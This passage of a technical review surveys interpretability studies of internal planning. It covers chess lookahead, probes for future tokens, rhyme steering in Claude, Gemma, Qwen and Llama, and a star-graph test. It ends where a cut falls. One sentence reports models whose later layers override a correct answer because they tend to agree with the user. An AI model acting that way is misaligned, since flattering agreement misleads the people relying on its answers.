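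However, the mechanism varied with the type of position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved, as in the knight puzzle. It also mattered more in lines that ended in checkmate. When the first three moves went to different squares, no single head mattered much. A general search procedure would presumably be less sensitive to these details. But the head responded to the same pattern of squares whether it came at the start of a line or two moves later, so it had learned something more general than a set of openings. Cruz concludes that the experiments cannot settle whether Leela is truly planning or matching sophisticated patterns.

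Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, studied a newer Leela network and found that it processes different candidate moves largely in parallel. In one position, White could checkmate immediately by capturing a pawn with the queen, but the network gave that move a probability of 28.8% and a different capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced the mistake to defence-related features that had too much influence on the choice.

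### Correct plans that the network doesn't follow

Mistakes of this kind are common in difficult puzzles. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out, for each layer, which move the original Leela network would choose if it stopped there. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which stopping at an intermediate layer gave the right move but the full network chose a different one.

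Lookahead still seemed to work in these puzzles. Disturbing the third move's square had the usual effect, and a probe predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that Leela solved. Probes on an untrained network also did worse on these puzzles, so part of the gap may not be due to lookahead.

The later layers tended to favour safe moves. About 87% of the correct solutions involved a sacrifice, but in 68% of cases Leela chose a quiet move that neither captured anything nor gave check. When Sandmann and colleagues steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of the puzzles. On a broader set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The researchers have not worked out exactly how the network favours safe moves, but steering in random directions helped much less.

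Besides choosing moves, Leela's network estimates the chance of winning from any position it receives. In 97% of these puzzles, it gave a higher estimate for the position after the correct move than for the position after the move it had chosen. Trying both moves and comparing the predicted outcomes would therefore have corrected nearly all of these mistakes. The full engine, which does this on a large scale, also finds the right moves if it has enough time to search.

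### What carries over to language models

The Sokoban network shows that planning can develop in a network that nobody designed to plan. But these results don't show that language models plan, and Jenner and colleagues say their own results allow no immediate conclusions about language models. Each network was trained on a single game in which one careless move can be fatal, so looking ahead was constantly useful, whereas much of a language model's training text can be predicted without it. Bush and colleagues also leave open whether a general-purpose agent would learn to plan in an arbitrary environment.

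The methods transfer to language models more easily than the findings do, though a game board makes them unusually simple to apply. Researchers could guess that information about a square would be in the activations for that square. Nobody knows in advance where a language model would keep a plan for repairing a program, which is one reason studies of internal planning in language models often use small, well-defined targets such as the last word of a rhyme. The benefit of waiting before acting also doesn't transfer directly. The Sokoban network can keep refining a plan by running the same layers again, but a standard language model has a fixed number of layers per token, which may limit how deeply it can search without writing out intermediate steps.

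Sandmann and colleagues' result suggests that a language model may contain a plan without acting on it. They cite studies in which a model's middle layers contained a correct answer that later layers replaced, because the prompt included false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user.

Written lookahead can also be wrong when the move it supports is optimal. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) describes language models trained by reinforcement learning to play a game with Xs and Os on a three-by-three board. In one case, the model justified its move by predicting a reply on a square that already held an X. In another, it wrote that only one square was empty when there were six. Both moves were optimal, but accurate predictions in the text can't explain why the model chose them.

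## Reading future text from a language model's activations

The simplest way to look for a plan inside a language model is to check whether its activations already contain information about text it has not yet written. The chess studies used the same approach to predict a network's third move from its activations before it had made its first. The results are harder to interpret for language because later words are often easy to guess from earlier ones, whether or not the model has a plan.

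### How to test whether later text is readable

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether, before a model continues a story, its activations already indicate which animal will appear. As in the rhyme study, the researcher can train a probe on the activations at the end of each prompt, labeling each prompt with the animal that appears in the continuation. The researcher should then compare the probe with a baseline that uses only the prompt text.

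A model computes its activations from the text, so they can't contain anything that the text doesn't already determine. If the model always picks its most probable token, the prompt determines the whole response. A probe can therefore only show that future text is easier to predict from the activations than from the text so far. Showing this requires comparing the probe with a predictor that uses only the text, a baseline that is easy to neglect. If a story begins beside a pond, for example, a reader might guess that a duck will appear, so a probe that predicts the duck better than chance may have detected only the pond.

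### Future Lens

*Future Lens* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested how much the activations at a single token reveal about the next few tokens in GPT-J-6B, an open model with 28 layers. For example, the model continues "Madison Square Garden is located in" with "New York City". Its activations at "in" have to produce "New", and the study tested whether they also carry information about "York".

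Simple linear probes at a middle layer predicted the second token ahead about 25% of the time. Another method copied the activations from "in" to the end of an unrelated prompt and checked whether GPT-J would then produce "York". The prompt was a string of ten artificial tokens, trained to draw out as much information as possible. This method's accuracy peaked at more than 48% in the middle layers, compared with 20.1% for a baseline built from counts of neighbouring tokens in 900,000 documents.

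The higher figure needs some qualification. GPT-J received the correct token in between, so it already had "New" when it predicted "York". Pal and colleagues also used only passages where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, and these were probably easier than average. Their baseline used only which words tend to be neighbours and ignored the rest of the sentence, but someone who had read "Madison Square Garden" could also have supplied "York". In another example, the activations after "Marty McFly from" yielded "Back to the Future", but GPT-J may simply have recalled the film.

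### Pre-caching and breadcrumbs

In *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) introduced the idea of pre-caching, in which a model does extra computation at the current token to help it predict later ones. They contrasted this with "breadcrumbs", in which the model computes only what it needs for the next token, and the results happen to be useful later too.

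To distinguish pre-caching from breadcrumbs, the researchers used "myopic" training, which prevents errors in predicting later tokens from adjusting earlier computation. This training can still produce breadcrumbs, but it doesn't reward pre-caching. If a myopic model predicts text almost as well as a normally trained one, pre-caching can't matter much.

They first built an artificial task in which pre-caching should help. The network reads a series of random numbers $x_n$ and must give an output $y_n$ for each one. Usually $y_n$ is just $x_n$, but with probability $p$ it is

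$$y_n = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \sin(10\,x_{n-i})$$

Computing $\sin(10\,x_n)$ as soon as $x_n$ arrives doesn't help with $y_n$, but it saves the network from computing ten sines at once later. Normally trained networks did compute it early, even when $p$ was 0.01, which left a 90% chance that no later output would need a given sine. Their error was at most 0.096, compared with 0.97 to 1.26 for the myopic networks and 1.26 for always answering zero. The probes in this experiment were linear and couldn't have computed the sines themselves, so the information must have come from the network.

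The result was different for ordinary English. A small GPT-2 model had a prediction error of 3.28 after normal training and 3.40 after myopic training. A version that could use only the current token had an error of 5.33, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit of having earlier text. Wu and colleagues concluded that breadcrumbs explain most of what small models carry forward. In a family of models from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, the gap between normal and myopic training widened with size. Even the largest is small by current standards, so pre-caching could matter much more in today's models.

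The gap was also much wider, at 0.76, in the small models that Rofin and colleagues trained on children's stories. Their myopic training was stricter because it also prevented later errors from adjusting the weights that make earlier activations available to later tokens. This stricter training may account for some of the difference.

In Gemma 2, Rofin and colleagues estimated how far each feature serves later tokens. They removed the feature at position $i$ and measured $d_j$, the resulting change in the model's prediction of token $j$. They then calculated

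$$Q = \frac{\sum_{j>i+1} d_j}{d_{i+1}}$$

A feature with a high $Q$ mainly affects tokens after the next one. Features with very high or very low $Q$ were unusually likely to concern code and other formal text. The high values make sense because a program often has to refer back to something many lines earlier. But high-$Q$ features were less useful than others for predicting the next few tokens, which Rofin and colleagues consider strong evidence for breadcrumbs. Being able to predict the next few tokens from a model's activations is therefore poor evidence of planning. However, this test might miss a plan for a whole response, because such a plan need not specify any of those tokens.

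### Predicting properties of a whole response

In *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) looked for such plans by training probes to predict properties of a response that its first word doesn't reveal, such as its length, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, the animal in a story, or the final answer to a multiple-choice question. They tested four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, each in a chat version and a base version not yet trained to follow instructions.

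The table shows how well the probes predicted response length. A rank correlation of 1 means the probe ranked the responses in the correct order, and 0 means its order was unrelated to the true one. For the "new prompts" columns, the researchers tested the probes on a different collection of prompts from the one used in training.

| Model | Chat version | Chat version, new prompts | Base version | Base version, new prompts |
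|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 0.85 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.30 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.34 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.80 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.23 |

In the chat versions, the probes' predictions of the number of steps in a solution correlated with the actual number at 0.67 to 0.82. Probes also did better than chance at predicting which of the four most common animals a story would feature and which of five options the model would give as its final answer. Dong and colleagues asked for an explanation before each answer and discarded stories that named the animal in the first two words, so that the next token would not reveal the result. When asked to estimate the length of their own responses, the models did much worse than the probes.

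The researchers conclude that models plan at least part of a response as soon as they have read the prompt. But they compared their probes with chance, not with a predictor that had read the prompt, and the prompt itself can contain clues to the response. "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" invites a longer answer than a question about a date. One of their multiple-choice questions asks where Sammy might go to be "where the people were", and the correct option is "populated areas". The weaker results on new prompts suggest that the probes relied partly on peculiarities of the original dataset.

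The data also included activations from partway through responses, sometimes only a few tokens before the animal or answer appeared, so the scores don't measure only what was readable at the end of the prompt. Dong and colleagues leave open whether the information they found influences what the model writes.

### A readable future without a plan

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the counterexample of a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict this model's output many tokens ahead, although the model only needs to add two to the last number.

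The researchers repeated the animal experiment to test whether the story results were of this kind. They gave each model the first sentence of a children's story and asked it to continue with a sentence that introduced a new animal. In Llama-3-8B, one of the original models, the probes again did well, scoring 0.6 to 0.7, where chance is about 0.25. The probes scored close to 0.6 in two newer Qwen models and below 0.5 in the others.

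The researchers then paired prompts that had led to different animals, say a fox and a parrot. They copied the activations from every layer at the last token of the parrot prompt into the fox prompt and let the model continue. If those activations determined the animal, the model should write about a parrot. Every model tested switched to the other prompt's animal in fewer than 10% of cases and kept the original animal in at least 70%. The swap worked more often in Llama-3-8B than in the Qwen models.

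This shows that the activations the probes read do not determine the animal alone. The model could still have chosen it earlier in the prompt, because the swap left the story's first sentence in place. Two models in the rhyme study similarly relied on the earlier word "fright". However, the sentences did not prepare for a particular animal. In one, "a small, curious fox" ran into a garage, but that description could fit almost any animal.

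### How far ahead the information reaches

To avoid the risk that a probe solves the problem by itself, *Internal Planning in Language Models* measures mutual information, or how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The researchers trained networks to compress a model's activations into a small set of codes. One code $a$ summarised all the activations before the model began its answer, and another code $b$ summarised the final-layer activations from which it chose a later token. They then counted how often each pair occurred and calculated

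$$I(A;B) = \sum_{a,b} p(a,b)\,\log\frac{p(a,b)}{p(a)\,p(b)}$$

This quantity is zero if $a$ reveals nothing about $b$. It is one bit if $b$ has two equally likely values and $a$ always reveals which one will occur. The result depends on how the networks compress the activations, so the researchers compare values only within the same experiment and don't treat any value as a direct measure of planning.

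Researchers trained small models from scratch on two kinds of task. In the first, the model continued sentences in an invented grammar, where the next token depends heavily on its neighbours. The model's activations contained about a fifth as much information about its choice ten tokens ahead as about its next choice.

In the second task, the model received a list of links between numbered points and had to write a path from point 1 to point 2. Given the links 1–5, 5–9, 9–2, 1–7, 7–4 and 4–2, for example, it could answer "1 5 9 2" or "1 7 4 2". The information didn't fall off as it had in the first task. On these four-point paths, the activations contained more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as one would expect if the model worked backwards from the goal. But the second intermediate point is linked directly to the goal, so it may just be easier to identify.

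The same kind of model therefore carried information about text much further ahead when its task required it. A model can do well on the grammar without looking far ahead, but it can't reliably choose the first step in path-finding without computing where that step leads.

Each path-finding problem had two correct paths and an incorrect decoy, and the three shared no intermediate points. When a model solved a problem, the researchers measured how much its earlier activations revealed about the correct path it had not used, compared with the decoy. For the model with ordinary training, the activations revealed 7.60 times as much about the unused correct path as about the decoy on four-point paths, but only 1.45 times as much on six-point paths. For a model trained to predict several tokens at once, the ratios were 6.29 and 1.82.

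The models evidently distinguished both correct paths from the decoy, but they may not have compared the two correct paths with each other. If either path could be the answer, a good next-token predictor has to give some probability to the first step of each, and this alone would leave information about both in its activations.

### False first steps

Information about later text can also become easier to read from the activations as a response goes on. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B each write 69 lists of 60 guesses at the heights of random British adults. They used the activations after each guess to predict later guesses, and the predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens, or about three guesses, the predictions improved as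 the list grew. Late in the lists, they accounted for nearly 80% of the variation in Llama's guesses and close to 100% in Qwen's.

Yan and colleagues suggest that a model starts with an uncertain plan because a human-written prompt is slightly unfamiliar to it, and that the plan becomes more definite as the model's own text makes the context more familiar. The objection about 0, 2, 4, 6 applies here too, because the models always chose their most probable token, which can lead to repetitive lists, and the study has no baseline that uses only the earlier guesses. The researchers also fitted thousands of activations to just 69 lists, and they report how well the fit matched those lists but not how well it predicted new ones.

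The "false first steps" come from a second experiment, in which the models received 64 random numbers from a bell-shaped distribution and had to continue the list. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number was −1.9 on average, but its later numbers settled close to 10, so the early errors didn't carry over to the rest of the list.

When the researchers replaced the original numbers with 64 numbers Llama had written, its first number averaged 9.4. This fits their explanation, but the same change made the first number less accurate when the true average was −30, and it made no clear difference to Qwen in any condition. The experiment also didn't examine activations. A model could correct its early errors without a plan by estimating the average again before each number.

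### What a probe can establish

Probes can be useful even if the information they read isn't part of a plan. Dong and colleagues suggest using them to reserve computing power for long responses or to catch likely errors before the model has finished writing. These uses require only accurate predictions, so a warning that an answer will probably be wrong is useful even if the activations it is based on don't cause the error.

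A claim that a model plans requires evidence that its activations predict its response better than a capable reader of the same text could, and that changing those activations changes what it writes.

Failing to find information is also weak evidence that a model has no plan. In *Future Lens*, the linear probes recovered only about half as many tokens as the trained prompt from the same layer of the same model. A plan might be stored in a form that a particular probe can't detect, or at a position nobody has checked.

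## Changing a language model's internal plan to see what follows

If a model chooses the last word of a line before it writes the rest, changing its internal representation of that word should change the whole line. The best-known test of this idea appeared in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, March 2025). The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

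### The rabbit at the line break

Lindsey and colleagues trained a substitute for part of Claude's network to make its activations readable. The substitute is built from 30 million "features". Only a few are active on any one piece of text, and many respond to something a person can name, such as the word "rabbit" or a rhyme sound. The researchers then traced backwards from "rabbit" to find the features that had produced it.

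The trace showed that at the line break after "grab it", before Claude had written any of the second line, features for the sound "it" had activated features for two words that would fit, "rabbit" and "habit". These word features contributed to the choice of "rabbit" several tokens later.

The substitute network is only approximate, so the researchers checked this account by changing the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude wrote lines such as "His hunger was a powerful habit". The last word changed, and the comparison with an animal disappeared too. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had helped produce the word "like" by activating features that are usually active before phrases such as "like a".

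The researchers also tried the change at different tokens, one at a time, suppressing both planned words and adding a feature for "green" taken from another poem. The ending changed only when they did this at the line break.

The researchers then added "rabbit" or "green" features in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. One poem began "The silver moon casts its gentle light", which Claude normally continued with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" added, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit". Other lines were less graceful, such as one about a bot "who tried to be helpful and green". One line listed as a success ends in "hare", so the "rabbit" feature may represent the animal rather than the exact word.

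This is strong evidence that a representation at the line break can control both the ending and the words leading to it. It is less clear how often Claude relies on such a representation when researchers don't intervene. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either their substitute network lacked the right features or Claude wasn't planning. The study also doesn't show how Claude chose between its two candidate words, or whether it compared the lines they would lead to.

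### Forward and backward planning

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen count a model as planning only if the same internal representation causes it to write a word beyond the next one (forward planning) and to write earlier words that prepare for that word (backward planning).

Suppose a model reads "The capital of Texas" and continues with "is Austin". It may already represent "Austin" at the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". This would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was.

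The choice between "a" and "an" is a better test because it depends on the word that follows. Hanna and Ameisen asked five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To choose "an" reliably, a model has to predict that the word after it will be "accountant". All five models did well when the correct article was "a", which is much more common. When it was "an", the two smallest models always wrote "a", the 4B and 8B models were sometimes right, and the 14B model was right more than 80% of the time.

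In a similar test, models continued the text "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could calculate the answer but still produced phrases like "there are 1 dog", so inability to work out the next word doesn't fully explain why the smaller models failed.

To see what the models were doing, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which resemble the substitute network in the Claude study. Each transcoder imitates one part of one layer. For an input $h$, it calculates

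$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h}' = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $f$ is a simple fixed function, and each number in $z$ is the activation of one feature. Training adjusts the other quantities so that $\hat{h}'$ matches the layer's real output while most of the numbers in $z$ are zero.

In the 14B model, the description of the job activated features for "accountant". These activated features that promote writing that word, which in turn activated features that promote "an". The researchers tested this chain in two ways:

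1. Where a model had chosen the right article, they set the features for the planned word to zero. Performance fell on the "an" examples but not on the "a" examples, probably because the models write "a" by default.
2. Where a model had chosen the wrong article, they multiplied those features by five. The models then wrote "an" correctly much more often, including the 4B and 8B models. Multiplying random features didn't help.

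The middle-sized models seem to have the beginnings of the same mechanism. Far fewer features for the planned word were active when these models wrongly wrote "a" than when they correctly wrote "an". The two smallest models rarely had any active.

The "accountant" features raise the probability of "an" partly through intermediate features, so the simpler explanation, direct association, can't account for the whole effect. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by changing the "accountant" features again while holding all other features fixed, so that only a direct effect could reach the output. Multiplying the features then made performance worse as often as better, and removing them hurt it less than before.

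Alternatively, the model may treat "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen consider this unlikely because they found similar mechanisms for "there is 1", which is harder to see as a single unit. Their results for the Spanish articles "el" and "la" were weaker.

In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found a related effect in all 23 open models they tested, the smallest of which had 1 billion parameters. They used questions that suggested one of two nouns, such as "eye" and "heart", and calculated the average difference between the activations at the question mark. Adding this difference to a question about an eye made the model more likely to answer "heart" and to write "a" before it.

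This result need not conflict with the failure of the smallest Qwen-3 models, because making "a" more likely is easier than choosing the right article without help. The added difference could also contain a direct preference for "a" over "an", the kind of shortcut that Hanna and Ameisen designed their test with fixed features to detect.

### Rhymes and phrases in Qwen-3

The article test requires a model to plan only one word ahead. To look for longer plans, Hanna and Ameisen had the Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets. The 14B model rhymed about 60% of the time.

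The model usually started the second line with little sign of a plan. Near the end of that line, features that detect an approaching line ending caused the model to retrieve the rhyme sound from the end of the first line. For example, after "Fury burns where calm once stayed", the model wrote "Hope flickers where the shadows laid".

The researchers then tried to change the rhyme. At the end of the first line, they multiplied the features for its sound by −3 and added the rhyme features from another couplet at seven times their usual strength. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is evidence of forward planning.

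To test for backward planning, they took the second lines written with and without this steering, removed the last word of each, and had the steered model finish them. If the words in the steered lines had led up to the new rhyme, the model should have reached it more often from those lines. But it reached the new rhyme about equally often from both. Without steering, the model finished even the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. Steering had changed the middle of the lines, but not in a way that clearly led up to the new ending.

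For a few couplets, the 14B model had features for a specific upcoming word. One feature promoted "night" before the model wrote "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen activated features like this while models continued children's stories, and the models often wrote the word. Larger models sometimes built a phrase around it, such as "had a recurring dream". But few continuations included the word, made sense and prepared for it, and the results were sensitive to how strongly the features were activated. The 14B model seems able to plan a phrase, but there is little evidence that it plans a whole line.

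### Steering rhymes in 23 open models

Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They wrote $\bar{x}_1$ for the average activation at one layer and token over lines ending in one sound, such as "-ing", and $\bar{x}_2$ for the average over lines ending in another, such as "-ight". To steer a model from the first sound to the second, they added

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_2 - \bar{x}_1)$$

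at a single token, usually the last word of the first line. After "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". Steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Except for the weakest rhymers, the models produced the new rhyme about as often as they normally produced the correct one.

To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model supply a last word. One shortened line was "And stood for years, enduring every", which had originally ended in "trick". Without the first line, the model has no reason to rhyme, so if it still tends to choose an "-ick" word, the rest of the line must lead towards one. Every model chose a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, at similar rates for steered and normal lines.

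An ordinary second line might lead to a rhyming word because it shares a topic with the first line, but this is less likely for steered lines, whose first lines ended in a different sound. The test doesn't show how early the model began preparing for the rhyme. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that carry rhyme information into the second line. Copying these heads' activations from a steered run into an unsteered one reproduced 59% to 93% of the effect of steering in four couplets. But the heads made an important difference only at certain words, usually near the end of the line. This resembles the late attention to earlier text that Hanna and Ameisen found in Qwen-3.

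Steering at the last word of the first line has another problem. Making the activations at "wing" resemble those of an "-ight" word is much like editing the prompt. A model that doesn't plan, and uses the first line only when it has to produce the rhyme, would also change its ending. Changing the rhyme by steering here therefore can't distinguish a plan from a memory of the first line.

The line break has no rhyme sound of its own, so an effect from steering there is better evidence that the model has prepared something for the next line. Steering there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B, where it was almost as effective as steering at the last word.

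### Which models use the line break

Ma and Rui found the same contrast between the two positions by patching activations instead of adding an average difference. They used five pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "doom" and "dread". When they copied activations from the "dread" version into the "doom" version, one model wrote "when suddenly they heard a creaking bed". The table shows how often the rhyme switched when they patched every layer at one token.

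| Model | Patched at last word | Patched at line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15% | 2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 42% | 7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53% | 2% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 3B | 87% | 0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
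| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

The rhyme could be decoded with probes at the line break in the largest model of each family, but only Gemma-3-27B used it there. Patching one of its 62 layers succeeded 63% of the time, though this is a rough estimate from five pairs of prompts, whose rates ranged from 40% to 90%. Ma and Rui repeated the test with steering and found the same difference between the three largest models.

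In Gemma-3-27B's early layers, patching the last word before the line break changes the rhyme. From around layer 30, patching the line break changes it instead. Ma and Rui traced this transfer of rhyme information to five attention heads in layers 28 and 30. Patching any single head did nothing, but patching only what all five carried from the last word to the line break switched 57% of rhymes. That is about 90% of the effect of replacing all the activations at the line break. Patching random sets of heads had no effect.

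Ma and Rui scored only the rhyme, so their results don't show whether Gemma-3-27B writes the rest of the line to fit the rhyme. Maar and colleagues' test with the first line removed suggests it does.

Smaller models probably don't use the line break this way. In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) tried to repeat the Claude experiment on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. Adding a feature at the line break had a strong effect, but on a word other than the rhyme. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the feature for "around" made it the first word of the next line in 703 of 720 samples. One of these lines, "Around the town, she went about", kept the original rhyme.

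Jacopin then replaced all of Gemma 2 2B's activations at the line break with those from a poem with a different rhyme. Of 1,260 lines, 11 switched to that rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. The difference could be due to chance, and a switching rate of 1.4% would have been large enough to detect.

### Improvised verse and planned code

A correct rhyme doesn't prove that the model planned it. Nainani and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B the first line of the carrot couplet, and it continued with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" affected the output only immediately before that word, and suppressing them earlier didn't change the line. Other features responded to sounds such as "et" or to expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab". The model apparently combined these clues just before writing "habit".

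The same model did appear to plan when writing code. Of 60 programming problems that it solved, Nainani and colleagues classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the others unclassified. One task was to sort pairs by their second item, which has index 1 in Python. When the model was about to write a comma, a feature for the later "1" was already active. Suppressing this feature made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma, so it never specified the second item and the program failed its test.

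Another example is less convincing. The task was to find a tetrahedral number, whose formula is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. The researchers traced a plan for the "2" in this formula back to the word "find" in the instructions. But the instructions apparently named the type of number only after that word, and a model's activations can't reflect text it has not yet read. A feature at "find" therefore can't have been a plan for this formula. Suppressing the feature changed the program, but it could have done so without disrupting a plan.

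Nainani and colleagues also tested the base version of the model. It solved all 11 improvised problems but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. On the tetrahedral task, it had features for both the correct "2" and a minus sign that led to a wrong formula. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign, the model wrote the correct formula. They concluded that the base model can already make plans, and that training a model to follow instructions improves its choice among them.

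### Editing a plan described in words

Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from 2024, but Anthropic has since repeated the carrot experiment on a much more capable model, Claude Opus 4.6. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used a new method that turns activations into ordinary English. It uses two networks that start as copies of the model under study. One reads an activation $h$ and writes a description $z$, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training reduces the average error

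$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2$$

where $R(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. Training doesn't check whether the descriptions are true, however, and they sometimes include invented details. At the line break after "grab it", the description repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, but it also quoted a line about painting in a white jacket that was not in the prompt.

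The network that writes the descriptions could also have worked out the likely rhyme for itself. To check whether the rabbit mattered to Opus 4.6, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then converted both versions into activations. They called the difference $\Delta$ and added it at the line break, with strength $\alpha$:

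$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h \rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

When the steering was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, as in "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest that the plan may have more influence at another layer, may be spread over several tokens, or may be partly lost in the conversion.

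The experiment shows that changing activations at the line break can change the ending in Opus 4.6 too. The experiment is weaker evidence of backward planning, because the successful example keeps most of the original line. The method would also be hard to apply to agents at work. It writes about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so describing every token becomes impractical in transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

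### Why the studies disagree

The table compares what each study found about rhymes.

| Study | Models | Changing the rhyme | Preparing for the new rhyme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Worked at the line break, 70% of the time in 25 poems | Yes, in the examples shown |
| Fraser-Taliente and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | Worked at the line break about half the time in one poem | Little in the example shown |
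| *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* | Qwen-3, 0.6B to 14B | Worked at the end of the first line about 40% of the time in larger models | No clear sign |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1B to 32B | Worked at the last word in all models, but at the line break mainly in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B | More than chance |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6B to 70B | Worked at the last word in most models, but at the line break only in Gemma-3-27B | Not tested |
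| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | Worked only just before the rhyme | No |
| Jacopin | Four models, 0.6B to 2.6B | Did not work at the line break | No |

Much of the disagreement is about what counts as planning. Maar and colleagues conclude that planning is universal in models with at least 1 billion parameters, but for most models their evidence comes from steering the last word. If only effects at the line break count, their results largely agree with Ma and Rui's, and Gemma3 27B stands out in both studies. The claim that small models plan then depends mainly on the test with the first line removed, which a model could pass by preparing for the rhyme only a few words in advance.

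The methods for choosing features also differ. Lindsey and colleagues found Claude's planning features by tracing back from a finished line. Jacopin searched for features that promote a given word, which tends to find features that make a model write the word immediately. This could explain why "around" appeared at the start of the line, but not why patching failed in Gemma 2 2B, because patching requires no choice of features.

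Results can depend heavily on which feature a researcher picks and how strongly they change it. When Jacopin swapped one added feature for another in one small Qwen3 model, the increase in the target word's probability went from 3.5-fold to more than 30,000-fold, though the probability still reached only 0.9%. The best strength varied 25-fold between Jacopin's experiments, and the Claude study doesn't report the strengths it used. Maar and colleagues multiplied every steering vector by 1.5, but Jacopin found that the vectors' average size ranged from 4 in one model to 116 in another. The same multiplier therefore changed some models much more than others.

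Within the Qwen-3 family, larger models were better at choosing "an" and at switching to a new rhyme, and forward planning improved before backward planning. But size alone doesn't determine whether a model uses the line break, since Gemma2 9B does and Llama-3.1-70B doesn't. Tokenization may contribute, since Gemma models treat the comma and the line break as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama models combine them. It can't be the whole explanation, because Gemma-3 12B also separates them but doesn't use the line break.

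Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning develops late because it is hard to learn and helps little in ordinary training. A model has to represent the later word and learn how to prepare for it, and choosing the right article takes different skills from setting up a rhyme. If the model wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant", the training text supplies "an" anyway, so the mistake doesn't make the next word harder to predict. Reinforcement learning on a model's own writing may create more pressure to plan, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes. In Maar and colleagues' study, models trained to follow instructions scored higher on planning than their base versions, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

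## Planning tests with no written reasoning allowed

Rhyming requires planning only one word, so rhyming tests show little about how many steps a model can work out before it writes anything. *The Depth Ceiling* (Xu, Jettkant and Ruis, 2026) measures this with a path-finding puzzle whose answer is a single number. The model has to give the number immediately, so it must do all the planning in its activations.

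### The star-graph task

In a star graph, several branches of equal length run outwards from one point, the source. This one has three branches of three nodes:

```
           7 --- 2 --- 9
          /
source   4 --- 1 --- 8 --- 5   target
          \
           6 --- 3 --- 10
```

Instead of the drawing, the model gets a list of the links in random order (8–1, 4–7, 10–3, 5–8, 6–4, 2–9, 4–1, 7–2, 3–6), along with the source and the target. It has to name the first node on the route between them.

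The source links to 7, 1 and 6, and nothing near the source shows which is right. The efficient method is to work backwards from the target, node 5, which links only to 8. Node 8 leads to 1, and 1 leads to the source, so the answer is 1. A model could also follow all three branches outwards from the source at once, but it would have to keep track of three positions instead of one.

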